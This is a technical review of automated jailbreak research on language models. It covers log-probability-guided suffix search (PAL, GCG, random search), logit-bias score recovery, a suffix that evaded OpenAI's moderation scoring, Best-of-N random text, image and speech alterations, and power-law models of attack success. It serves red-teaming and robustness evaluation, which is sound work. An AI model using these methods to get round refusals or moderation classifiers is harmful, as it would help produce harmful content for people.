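PAL's successful searches on the November version of GPT-3.5 took 3,700 queries on average, compared with 29 for TAP. But nearly all of PAL's queries requested a single token, while TAP required full responses and used GPT-4 as its evaluator. Sitawarin and colleagues put the cost of a successful jailbreak at $0.53 for PAL and $1.68 for TAP. Query counts alone are therefore misleading for comparing a log-probability search with an attacker model.

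With full access to Llama-2-7B, an improved version of GCG made the model produce the intended opening words on 94% of requests after 1,000 steps. When random proposals replaced the gradients, the rate was 78%. The original GCG reached only 56%.

The improved version also corrected the format of the intended opening, and that correction alone raised GCG from 56% to 76%. The last two numbers therefore don't show that random search is better than gradients. The fair comparison is 78% with 94%, which suggests that gradients helped about as much as correcting this one detail of the objective.

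*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern on Vicuna-7B. It made GCG about twice as efficient by choosing more carefully which position in the suffix to change. Without gradients, the improved attack still outperformed the original GCG by about 30%. Again, the gradient-free attack beat the older method partly because of an improvement unrelated to gradients, and that improvement worked better with gradients. Both experiments used small open models from 2023, but both indicate that the gradient is a fairly weak guide to which token to change.

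### The objective and the starting point

Hayase and colleagues' main task was harder than an ordinary jailbreak because the model had to reproduce an exact harmful string. The program therefore had to score every token of the string instead of just the first. The log-probability of a string is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Hayase and colleagues tested 574 strings on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version of the model that continues a text, spending at most $1 per string. Success reached 79.6% at 10 cents per string and 86.0% at 20 cents. For 28% of the strings, though, the starting prompt worked before any search. When they started from random tokens instead, they succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings. They contrast this with attacks on image classifiers, where the starting point barely affects the result.

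A failed search could therefore mean that it began from a poor starting point. Running the same search for longer may not reveal the problem. A tester who reports a low success rate should say where the searches started and how many queries they used.

Producing an exact string is also a much stricter goal than harmful compliance. PAL, which trains a stand-in model on the target's responses, got harmful content from the November version of GPT-3.5 on 37 of 50 requests, but the model produced the intended opening word for word in only 6 of those. Counting only exact matches would have given a success rate of 12% instead of 74%.

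The same kind of search works on any system that returns a score. OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text, returned a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. Hayase and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would lower those numbers on 20 harmful strings. After 2,000 requests, they had a suffix that left 99.2% of 554 other strings unflagged, compared with about 34% without any suffix.

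### What the interface lets through

Returned log-probabilities are often noisy. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable), the log-probability of the first token still varied. Because the search keeps whatever scores best, a mediocre suffix that happens to get a high reading can replace a better one and then keep the search from accepting real improvements that get ordinary readings. Andriushchenko and colleagues say the noise made their search less effective, though it still succeeded most of the time.

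Hayase and colleagues measured the noise in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's log-probabilities by repeating one query 1,000 times. The log-probability of an eight-token string had a standard deviation of 0.068. The best and worst suffixes on the program's working list usually differed in log-probability by at least 3, more than forty times as much, so the team did not correct for noise. That seems reasonable for most of a search, but they note that the gap narrows when the search has made little progress, which is also when a false reading does the most damage.

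Noise affects the finished jailbreak too. Hayase and colleagues sent each of their solutions to the model a second time, and about 90% worked again. An attack that has worked only once may fail the next time, even at temperature zero.

Commercial interfaces also return only part of the distribution. OpenAI gave the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and when a model is about to refuse, an agreeable first word is often missing from that list. Andriushchenko and colleagues could usually bring the word into the top 20 by changing the prompt. The template therefore raises the chance of compliance and also gives the search a log-probability to increase, which it might otherwise lack.

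The two earlier attacks relied on a different feature, the logit-bias option, which lets a developer make chosen tokens more or less likely. Scoring a chosen string had been easy until around September 2023, when OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens that the user supplied. At the time of the attacks, the interface listed only the five most likely tokens. Both teams used logit bias to push the token they wanted onto the list, then corrected for the push to recover the token's original log-probability.

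To test each suffix, Sitawarin and colleagues needed two queries for every token of an intended opening that averaged 18 tokens, and they compared 32 suffixes at every step. Testing every suffix against the full opening would have used up 25,000 queries in 21 steps, so their program dropped a suffix as soon as the response departed from the intended words.

In March 2024, OpenAI changed the option so that it no longer affected the returned log-probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues say this made both attacks ineffective. Hayase and colleagues say a slower method of recovering the values still worked in May 2024 but cost much more. Either way, the change made an attack harder to run without making the model more robust. Testers who ran the same attack before and after March 2024 could have mistaken the interface change for better safety training.

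### Which interfaces return log-probabilities now?

In early 2024, Sitawarin and colleagues found that the APIs for OpenAI, Cohere, GooseAI and Google's older PaLM 2 models returned log-probabilities, but those for Anthropic, TogetherAI and Google's Gemini models did not. Since then, access has come to depend on whether the model reasons before it answers.

OpenAI still returns log-probabilities in some cases. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, lists options for log-probabilities and logit bias, but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every option. Under the current rule in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, and OpenAI's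 *GPT-6 Astra* lists only efforts from "low" to "max". Random search using log-probabilities is therefore impossible through the public interface on those two models, regardless of how hidden reasoning would affect the signal.

Developers' posts on OpenAI's forum fit this rule. One in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, and another in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A post in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that requesting the top 20 log-probabilities works for GPT-4.1 nano, a non-reasoning model. Microsoft also documents a log-probability option for chat models on Azure, its cloud service.

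Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models does not return log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* marks the log-probability option "Ignored", as does a newer Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, which covers Claude 4.7 and later models. The latest English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, explains that the interface ignores most unsupported options without giving an error. A tester who requests log-probabilities will therefore get a normal response without them.

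Google's position is less clear. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025, but developers have since reported on Google's forum that newer models don't return them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash. That would make Gemini 2.5 Flash an exception among reasoning models, but a developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* says the feature stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too. These posts are weaker evidence than documentation, and they don't cover Gemini 4.

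| Developer | Ordinary responses | Responses with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, on some models | No |
| Anthropic | No | No |
| Google | Announced for Vertex AI in 2025; current support unclear | Conflicting reports for Gemini 2.5; errors or missing values on later models |

An interface that returns log-probabilities may still allow too few requests for a random search. A developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached Google's daily limit on such requests after three calls, while a single search can need thousands of calls.

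Anyone can still run the attack on an open-weight model, because they can read its probabilities directly. The developers of closed models can do the same with their own systems. Outside testers of most closed reasoning models have to work from text alone, and they have less control over randomness than researchers had in 2024. OpenAI requires API users to omit the temperature setting when reasoning is on, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1.

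## How does Best-of-N sampling find jailbreaks?

Best-of-N sampling makes random, superficial changes to a request and sends the altered version to the model. After each failure, the program makes new changes to the original request and tries again, until it gets a harmful response or has made N attempts. The method needs neither log-probabilities nor an attacker model.

Best-of-N sampling makes each attempt independently, whereas PAIR and random search use earlier results to guide later attempts. It therefore misses anything the tester could have learned from the refusals, but it can send all its attempts at once, and a poor start doesn't affect later ones. The result also depends less on the tester's skill than it does in random search, because nobody has to write a clever template.

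For text, Hughes and colleagues shuffled letters inside words, changed the case of letters, and replaced a few characters. They kept the changes mild enough for a person to read the request. For models that accept images, they put the request in a picture as text with random fonts, colours, sizes and positions. For models that accept speech, they varied the speed, pitch and volume of a recording and added background sounds.

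### The 2024 results

The attack tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each of the 159 HarmBench requests for text, and up to 7,200 for images and speech. The target models ran at temperature 1. GPT-4o graded the responses, and people checked the ones it flagged. They counted a response as a jailbreak if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. This is a looser standard than the perfect score that Andriushchenko and colleagues required.

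The success rate at each N is an average over 100 simulated reorderings of the attempts, so it estimates what a tester should expect and doesn't depend on one lucky order.

| Target | Text, N = 100 | Text, N = 1,000 | Text, N = 10,000 | Images, N = 7,200 | Speech, N = 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 67% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 88% | not tested |
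| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 33% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 25% | 59% |

(The speech result for GPT-4o comes from its separate voice interface.)

When given each plain request once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of 159 (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none. More than half of the jailbreaks on the Claude and GPT models took no more than 100 attempts, while those on the Gemini models usually took longer.

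Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted text and image attacks better than any other model in the table, even though Hughes and colleagues had turned off its optional safety filter. But the attack succeeded on 59% of spoken requests, compared with 48% of text requests at the same N, so a developer can't assume that robustness to text carries over to speech.

Some of the success rates at high N are probably too low. When GPT-4o wrongly flagged a response, the search on that request stopped before using its remaining attempts, and the human reviewer then recorded a failure. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the success rate levels off on Claude 3 Opus, which could be mistaken for a limit of the attack.

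The researchers also tested Best-of-N on two defended models. The first used circuit breakers, a training method meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Best-of-N succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for a Llama model of the same size without the defence. The second was Cygnet, Gray Swan's commercial system, which combines circuit breakers with undisclosed protections. The standard attack succeeded on 5% of requests. The rate rose to 67% (a figure caption gives 86%) after the researchers wrote a system prompt with Cygnet's defences in mind. About 90% of the flagged Cygnet responses contained a message showing that the defence had activated, but only after the model had revealed some harmful information.

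Combining Best-of-N with other published attacks cut the attempts needed to match its 6,000-attempt result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a few hundred.

### Is it the alterations or the repetition?

Both the wording of the request and the target's random choice of words vary between attempts. Hughes and colleagues separated their effects by removing each source of variation in turn.

The researchers first sent the unaltered request 500 times at temperature 1. The right-hand column below is calculated from their statements of how many times better the altered requests did.

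| Target | 500 altered versions | 500 plain repeats (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 7% |

(The paper's discussion of this test gives the higher rate to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the lower one to GPT-4o. Its detailed results have them the other way round, and the table follows those.)

Sending the same request repeatedly gets past some refusals, but altering the wording gets past many more. At temperature 0, repeating the plain request achieved almost nothing, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Altered requests still worked well, although their success rate on text was lower than at temperature 1, by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro). For most of these models, most of the variation the attack needed came from changing the wording.

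An invented example shows why fresh wording can matter. Suppose 1 in every 100 altered versions of a request gets a harmful response half the time, and the other 99 never do. The average attempt then succeeds 0.5% of the time. A tester who sends 100 fresh versions has a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>). A tester who picks one version and sends it 100 times has a chance of about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the chosen version never works.

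More generally, let p<sub>a</sub> be the chance that altered version a succeeds on one attempt, and p̄ the average of p<sub>a</sub> over all versions. Then

- N fresh versions all fail with probability (1 − p̄)<sup>N</sup>;
- N repeats of one randomly chosen version all fail with probability equal to the average of (1 − p<sub>a</sub>)<sup>N</sup>.

Trying a new randomly chosen version of a prompt on each of N attempts is at least as likely to produce a jailbreak as choosing one version at random and repeating it N times. For N above 1, the two probabilities are equal only if every version is equally likely to work. The more the versions differ in how likely they are to work, the more a tester gains by changing the wording each time.

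The 500-repeat test doesn't show that this happened, however, because it repeated the plain wording. The developer probably trained the model hardest to refuse that wording, so it could simply be less likely to succeed than a typical altered version. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) directly measured how much the chance of success varied between versions, by sampling 300 responses to each of 100 altered versions of every request. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 chat models, the fitted curves imply that most versions had almost no chance of success and a few had a good one, as in the invented example. On Gemma-2-9B, the chances were much more even. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which requires white-box access, but Biroli found the same general pattern with changes to the letters.

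### How good is plain repetition?

Measuring plain repetition shows whether an attack does better than resending the same prompt. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) included this baseline when comparing 19 attacks on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

| Target | 5 plain repeats | 80 plain repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 27% |
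| GPT-4o | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 9% |

An attack that succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna within 80 queries would therefore do worse than asking the same question 80 times. On Claude Sonnet 4, with the same limit of 80 queries, plain repetition scored 9%, while two attacks that use a language model to write prompts scored 1% and 3%. TAP scored 17%. Luo and Han also found that fixed role-play prompts almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, and suspect that developers have trained newer models to refuse them.

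Even these baselines may include some false successes. Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests and estimated, from an informal reading of the responses, that 42% of the requests eventually got a harmful answer, compared with 50% according to an automated grader. They did not determine how often repetition uncovers harmful answers that training had made rare, and how often it produces incoherent text that the grader counts as harmful.

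### Does a winning prompt work twice?

Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt to the same model another 100 times. At temperature 1, text prompts produced a harmful response about 30% of the time, image prompts 25% and speech prompts 15%. (The paper's introduction puts the overall figure at roughly 20%.) The text results differ a good deal by model:

| Target | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
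|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 15% |

These columns average 29% and 33%. Hughes and colleagues give 32% and 47% in the caption, but 47% can't be right because only the two Claude models exceed it.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" concludes that the method succeeds by exploiting randomness, not by finding reliable harmful patterns. That seems too strong for the Claude models. Only about 2.5% of the plain requests ever got a harmful response from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 500 attempts each. A prompt that works on 46% of attempts is far more reliable, so many of the successful prompts must have exploited a real weakness in the model. Others succeeded by chance. The two kinds are easier to distinguish at temperature 0, where most prompts work either nearly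 every time or almost never.

Nobody has found a simple rule for what makes a prompt work. Hughes and colleagues found no link between the type of alteration and the subject of the request. When they showed the models lists of successful and failed prompts, the models could not describe a difference. In speech tests, they applied the same 480 random alterations to every request on two Gemini models, and no single alteration worked on more than 4% of requests. Speeding up a successful recording by 10% before applying the same alteration cut its success rate to about a tenth.

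This helps explain how an attack without memory can do so well. If a slight change to a successful prompt usually makes it fail, trying to improve the best prompts step by step would help little. But the evidence for this comes from speech, and random search on text suffixes did benefit from building on earlier improvements when guided by log-probabilities.

### The same requests are hard for every model

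Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two pairs of runs on GPT-4o mini that differed only in their random seeds had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86. The ranking on one model therefore predicts the ranking on another almost as well as it predicts the ranking from a second run on the same model. The model with circuit breakers was an exception, at 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that circuit breakers protect against a different mix of requests than ordinary safety training does.

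A tester can predict which requests will be jailbroken first, but the number of attempts needed is much less predictable and can differ by orders of magnitude for the same request.

Because some requests are harder than others regardless of the model, the choice of requests also shifts every model's score in the same direction. This makes two Best-of-N results on different test sets hard to compare, even if N and the judge are the same. It also means that TAP's 60% on Claude 3 Opus with AdvBench requests and Best-of-N's 66% at N = 100 don't show which attack works better on that model.

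### Results on later models

Feng and colleagues ran the closest replication, using the same 159 requests and up to 1,000 attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, success reached 93% or 89%, depending on which of two automated judges graded the responses. On Llama-3.1-8B it reached 98% or 88%. Hughes and colleagues had reached 85% on the earlier GPT-4o mini with the same number of attempts, so a newer small model from the same developer was no harder to break. The comparison is rough because Hughes and colleagues had people check the flagged responses.

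The published 2025 version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* also reports jailbreaking o1, an early reasoning model. Replying to a reader's question online, Hughes and colleagues gave a success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts for the smaller o1-mini, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) used Best-of-N to get commercial models to reproduce copyrighted books, in tests run in August and September 2025. Success required a long verbatim match with the real book, checked by text comparison, so a vague or harmless response could not pass. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied after 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 after 5,179. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text without any jailbreak.

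Those two counts come from one run on each model, and the number of attempts before a first success varies widely by luck. If both models had the same small chance of being jailbroken on each attempt, their counts would still differ by a factor of 20 or more about one time in ten. The runs do show that random alterations could still get past the safeguards of two large commercial models in late 2025.

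Best-of-N has also become a standard test for defences. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method and tests it with the original Best-of-N code. At N = 7,200, the method lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama-2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma-2-2B. Three other defences did about as well on Gemma, with rates of 8% to 12%. PAIR and TAP had rarely succeeded against the undefended Llama-2 model, but Best-of-N succeeded on 91% of requests by N = 1,200. The low rates for PAIR and TAP came partly from their smaller query budgets, and a tester who used only those two attacks would have badly overestimated Llama-2's robustness.

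Developers have had time to prepare for this attack. Before publishing, Hughes and colleagues told other AI companies about it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they also released their code. The closest evidence on 2026 frontier models is consistent with developers being better prepared. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent 7,826 harmful requests to two Anthropic models under six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play. The disguises worked on 0.17% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% with Claude Fable 5. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of the requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5.

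However, Franco tried each disguise only once per request, while Best-of-N exploits small chances of success by making many attempts. If every request had a 0.17% chance of success on each attempt, 1,000 attempts on each request would break 82% of them. The extra attempts would add almost nothing if a few vulnerable requests accounted for all the successes and the rest had no chance.

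## How does success grow with the number of attempts?

ASR@N never falls as N grows, but how fast it rises depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. Two attacks with the same ASR@1 can therefore have very different success rates at N = 1,000.

### From one request to a test set

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds. In Best-of-N sampling, p is an average over all the possible alterations. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

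1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000. An attacker has a good chance of success after about 1/p attempts, and the chance that every attempt fails keeps shrinking exponentially after that.

For a test set of n requests with different values of p, the expected ASR@N is the average

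ASR@N = 1 − (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>N</sup>.

Suppose half the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001. The last column shows what would happen if every request had the average, p = 0.0505.

| N | Easy half | Hard half | ASR@N | ASR@N with equal requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
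| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The two test sets have the same ASR at N = 1 but differ by 44 points at N = 100. Once an easy request has produced a jailbreak, further successes on it don't raise ASR@N, so a high p on some requests can't make up for a low p on others. For a given average p, differences in p between requests lower ASR@N at every N above 1.

ASR on the mixed set also flattens temporarily, rising only from 52% at N = 50 to 55% at N = 100. A tester who stopped there might wrongly conclude that nearly half the requests were safe, although the attack would succeed on almost all of them by N = 10,000.

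The formula assumes that one attempt doesn't influence the next. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to predict success after many attempts from a small sample, and it excludes attacks that use earlier results to write the next prompt, such as PAIR. But PAIR's streams share no history, so a tester can still apply the formula by counting each whole stream as one attempt.

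### The power-law fit

In a real test set, p takes a whole range of values. Hughes and colleagues found that one formula described most of their Best-of-N results well:

−log(ASR@N) = aN<sup>−b</sup>.

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Taking logarithms again gives log(−log ASR@N) = log a − b log N, so plotting −log ASR@N against N gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This relationship is a power law, meaning that −log ASR@N is proportional to a fixed power of N. When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) almost equals the failure rate, 1 − ASR, so every tenfold increase in N divides the failure rate by about the same factor.

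Two published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000, are enough for an illustration:

- −log(0.41) = 0.892 and −log(0.78) = 0.248.
- b = log(0.892 / 0.248) / log(10,000 / 100) ≈ 0.278, or about 0.28.
- At N = 1,000, −log(ASR) ≈ 0.892 × 10<sup>−0.278</sup> ≈ 0.47, so ASR ≈ 62%.

The measured rate was 63%. This calculation is only an illustration. Hughes and colleagues' own fit used many values of N and left out the first five.

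To test forecasts, Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final result, at N = 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech. ASR on the six closed models they attacked with text rose by an average of 15 points between N = 1,000 and N = 10,000, so a forecast of no change would have had a much larger error.

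The forecasts were accurate for models with lower final success rates but consistently too low for models with higher ones. On GPT-4o, failures seemed to fall slightly faster than they would under a power law. A few other curves levelled off, probably because of judge errors.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives values of a and b for the same experiments. The last three columns compare the formula with the measured rates and show how many attempts it would take to reach 95% if the power law held indefinitely.

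| Target | a | b | Formula at N = 10,000 | Measured at N = 10,000 | N for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.637 | 0.492 | 96% | 95% | 5,800 |
| GPT-4o | 3.639 | 0.395 | 91% | 89% | 49,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.436 | 0.312 | 82% | 78% | 710,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.158 | 0.303 | 69% | 64% | 7.3 million |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.296 | 0.256 | 55% | 50% | 145 million |

The measured rates at N = 10,000 differ by less than a factor of two, but the values in the last column differ by a factor of 25,000. The figures for the Gemini models also come from extrapolating the formula hundreds or thousands of times beyond the data. These figures could be wrong by orders of magnitude if the true curve bends even slightly after N = 10,000, so it matters why the power law appears and whether it holds at larger N.

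### Where the power law comes from

For any one request, the chance that all N attempts fail should shrink exponentially with N, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential decline for individual requests in the data from Hughes and colleagues. The power law appears only in the average over requests.

After N attempts, the attack has probably succeeded on requests with p well above 1/N and failed on those with p well below it, so the share of requests still unbroken is roughly the share with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks by the same factor each time 1/N becomes ten times smaller, ASR follows a power law. With b = 0.3 the factor is about one half, so about half as many requests have p below 1 in 10,000 as below 1 in 1,000, and about a quarter as many have p below 1 in 100,000.

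Schaeffer and colleagues prove a precise version. If the density of p near zero is approximately Cp<sup>b−1</sup>, then for large N

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C Γ(b) N<sup>−b</sup>,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a lasting power law requires a density of this form near zero.

Some simple cases show how much the hardest requests matter. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the failure rate after N attempts is exactly 1/(N + 1), a power law with b close to 1. If the smallest possible p is 0.01 instead of 0, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. It also falls exponentially if every request has the same p.

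This explains why success on one model in the experiments, Llama 3 8B, rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had succeeded on every request within the limit, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve. But that explanation may depend on how strictly the responses are graded. Hughes and colleagues reported 94% success on an 8B Llama model after people had checked the flagged responses.

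Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the data. Best-of-N stops at the first success, so the data show how many attempts that success took, not how often attempts succeed. If p is 0.001, the first success has a 10% chance of coming within about 105 attempts and a 10% chance of taking more than 2,300, so one waiting time is a poor estimate of p. They suspect this is why two ways of estimating b agreed less well for jailbreaks than for mathematics problems, where the experimenters had made all 10,000 attempts at each problem.

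Nobody has shown why the difficulty of requests should follow this pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report tidy patterns. If so, b depends on the test set as well as the model, and choosing different harmful requests could change it.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If the distribution of p determines the whole curve, a tester can estimate that distribution from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest of the curve. This is difficult because a request with no successes in 100 attempts might have a p of 1 in 200 or 1 in a million. The naive method sets p to the observed rate of zero and predicts that the request will never succeed.

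Feng and colleagues avoid this by assuming that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with density proportional to p<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − p)<sup>β−1</sup>. They choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. Seeing no successes in 100 attempts is then evidence that p is small, but doesn't prove that it is zero.

Under this assumption, the expected failure rate is

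1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N<sup>−α</sup>.

The expression on the right is a power law with a fixed exponent, α, and becomes accurate once N is large compared with β. Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With those values, attempts succeed 9% of the time on average, and ASR is about 74% at N = 100, 89% at N = 1,000 and 96% at N = 10,000.

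Their preferred method needs only α and the success rate already measured after n attempts:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)<sup>α</sup>.

For example, if the attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the remaining 40% should shrink by a factor of 10<sup>0.4</sup>, or 2.5, by N = 1,000. That leaves 16% and gives an ASR of 84%. (One passage in the paper claims that risk grows faster with N when α is small, but this formula gives the opposite.)

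Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-8B with two judges, twelve combinations in all. They predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts at each of 159 requests. Their average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. For random text alterations on GPT-4.1 mini with one judge, the measured rate was 93%, while their prediction was 89% and the naive prediction was 77%. Estimating the number of attempts needed for a chosen success rate was harder. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that three of the combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

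Nine of the twelve predictions of ASR@1,000 were slightly too low, two were slightly too high and one was exact. The twelve aren't independent tests, because the combinations share targets and requests, but Hughes and colleagues' forecasts also tended to be too low. A failure rate that falls faster at large N than it would with a fixed exponent would explain both patterns.

### Why attack rankings change

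The same experiments show that the best attack at N = 1 may not be the best at N = 1,000. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, beat random text alterations on the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini. The random alterations had overtaken it by N = 15, and at N = 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

An attack's success rate can start high and then grow slowly if the attack works easily on some requests and hardly at all on others. In the mixed test set described earlier, half the requests have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001, so the attack succeeds on about 5% of requests at N = 1 and 55% at N = 100. A second attack with p = 0.01 on every request succeeds on only 1% at N = 1 but 63% at N = 100. A ranking of attacks, or of models, therefore applies only to the N at which it was measured.

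### Getting more from a small sample

Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, and explain why a straight line fitted to early results can give very inaccurate predictions. The points all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others, whereas ordinary line-fitting assumes independent, equally noisy points. A power law may also hold only for large N, in which case a line fitted to small N has the wrong slope. In their tests, straight-line fits sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

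The apparent conflict with Hughes and colleagues' fairly accurate forecasts may be due to the very different amounts of data. Hughes and colleagues used up to 1,000 attempts per request to predict success at up to 10,000. In the main comparison by Kazdan and colleagues, the forecasts used a total of 10,000 attempts shared among 100 to 200 problems, or about 50 to 100 each, and extended as far as N = 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues accept that straight-line fits may become more useful as the sample grows.

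If the tester has already made at least N attempts at each request, no distribution is necessary. For a request with s successes in m attempts, an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − C(m − s, N) / C(m, N),

where C(m, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from m. This is one minus the chance that N attempts picked at random from the m all turn out to be failures. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for N = 10 is 19%. The formula can't give an answer for N = 1,000 because nobody can pick 1,000 attempts from 100.

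Kazdan and colleagues also change how the tester divides attempts among requests. Their program always tries the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Learning whether an easy request has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 wastes attempts, because it will succeed within a few tries either way, and the hardest requests determine ASR at large N. In simulations with one very hard request among many easy ones, this method did much better than dividing attempts equally. On real data, the researchers could not easily separate its benefit from that of the Beta fit.

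More data would not correct a wrong assumption about the distribution. Kazdan and colleagues show that with unlimited attempts at a fixed set of requests, their forecast converges to the one given by the best-fitting Beta distribution, and that forecast may still be wrong.

### Does the power law last?

The Beta distribution implies a fixed exponent for large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the shape of the curve. They sampled Llama and OLMo models repeatedly, both with plain requests and with prompts produced by GCG or another automated attack, AutoDAN. Without an attack, failures followed a power law. Under strong attacks, they fell faster, in line with the formula

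1 − ASR@N ≈ C N<sup>−ν</sup> e<sup>−μN</sup>.

The exponential factor, e<sup>−μN</sup>, applies if even the hardest request has some minimum chance of getting a harmful response. If that minimum is 1%, μ is about 0.01, so this factor alone cuts failures by a factor of about 2.7 with each additional 100 attempts. How closely the results follow a power law also depends on the strength of the target. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from a power law under attack, while a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, followed one closely.

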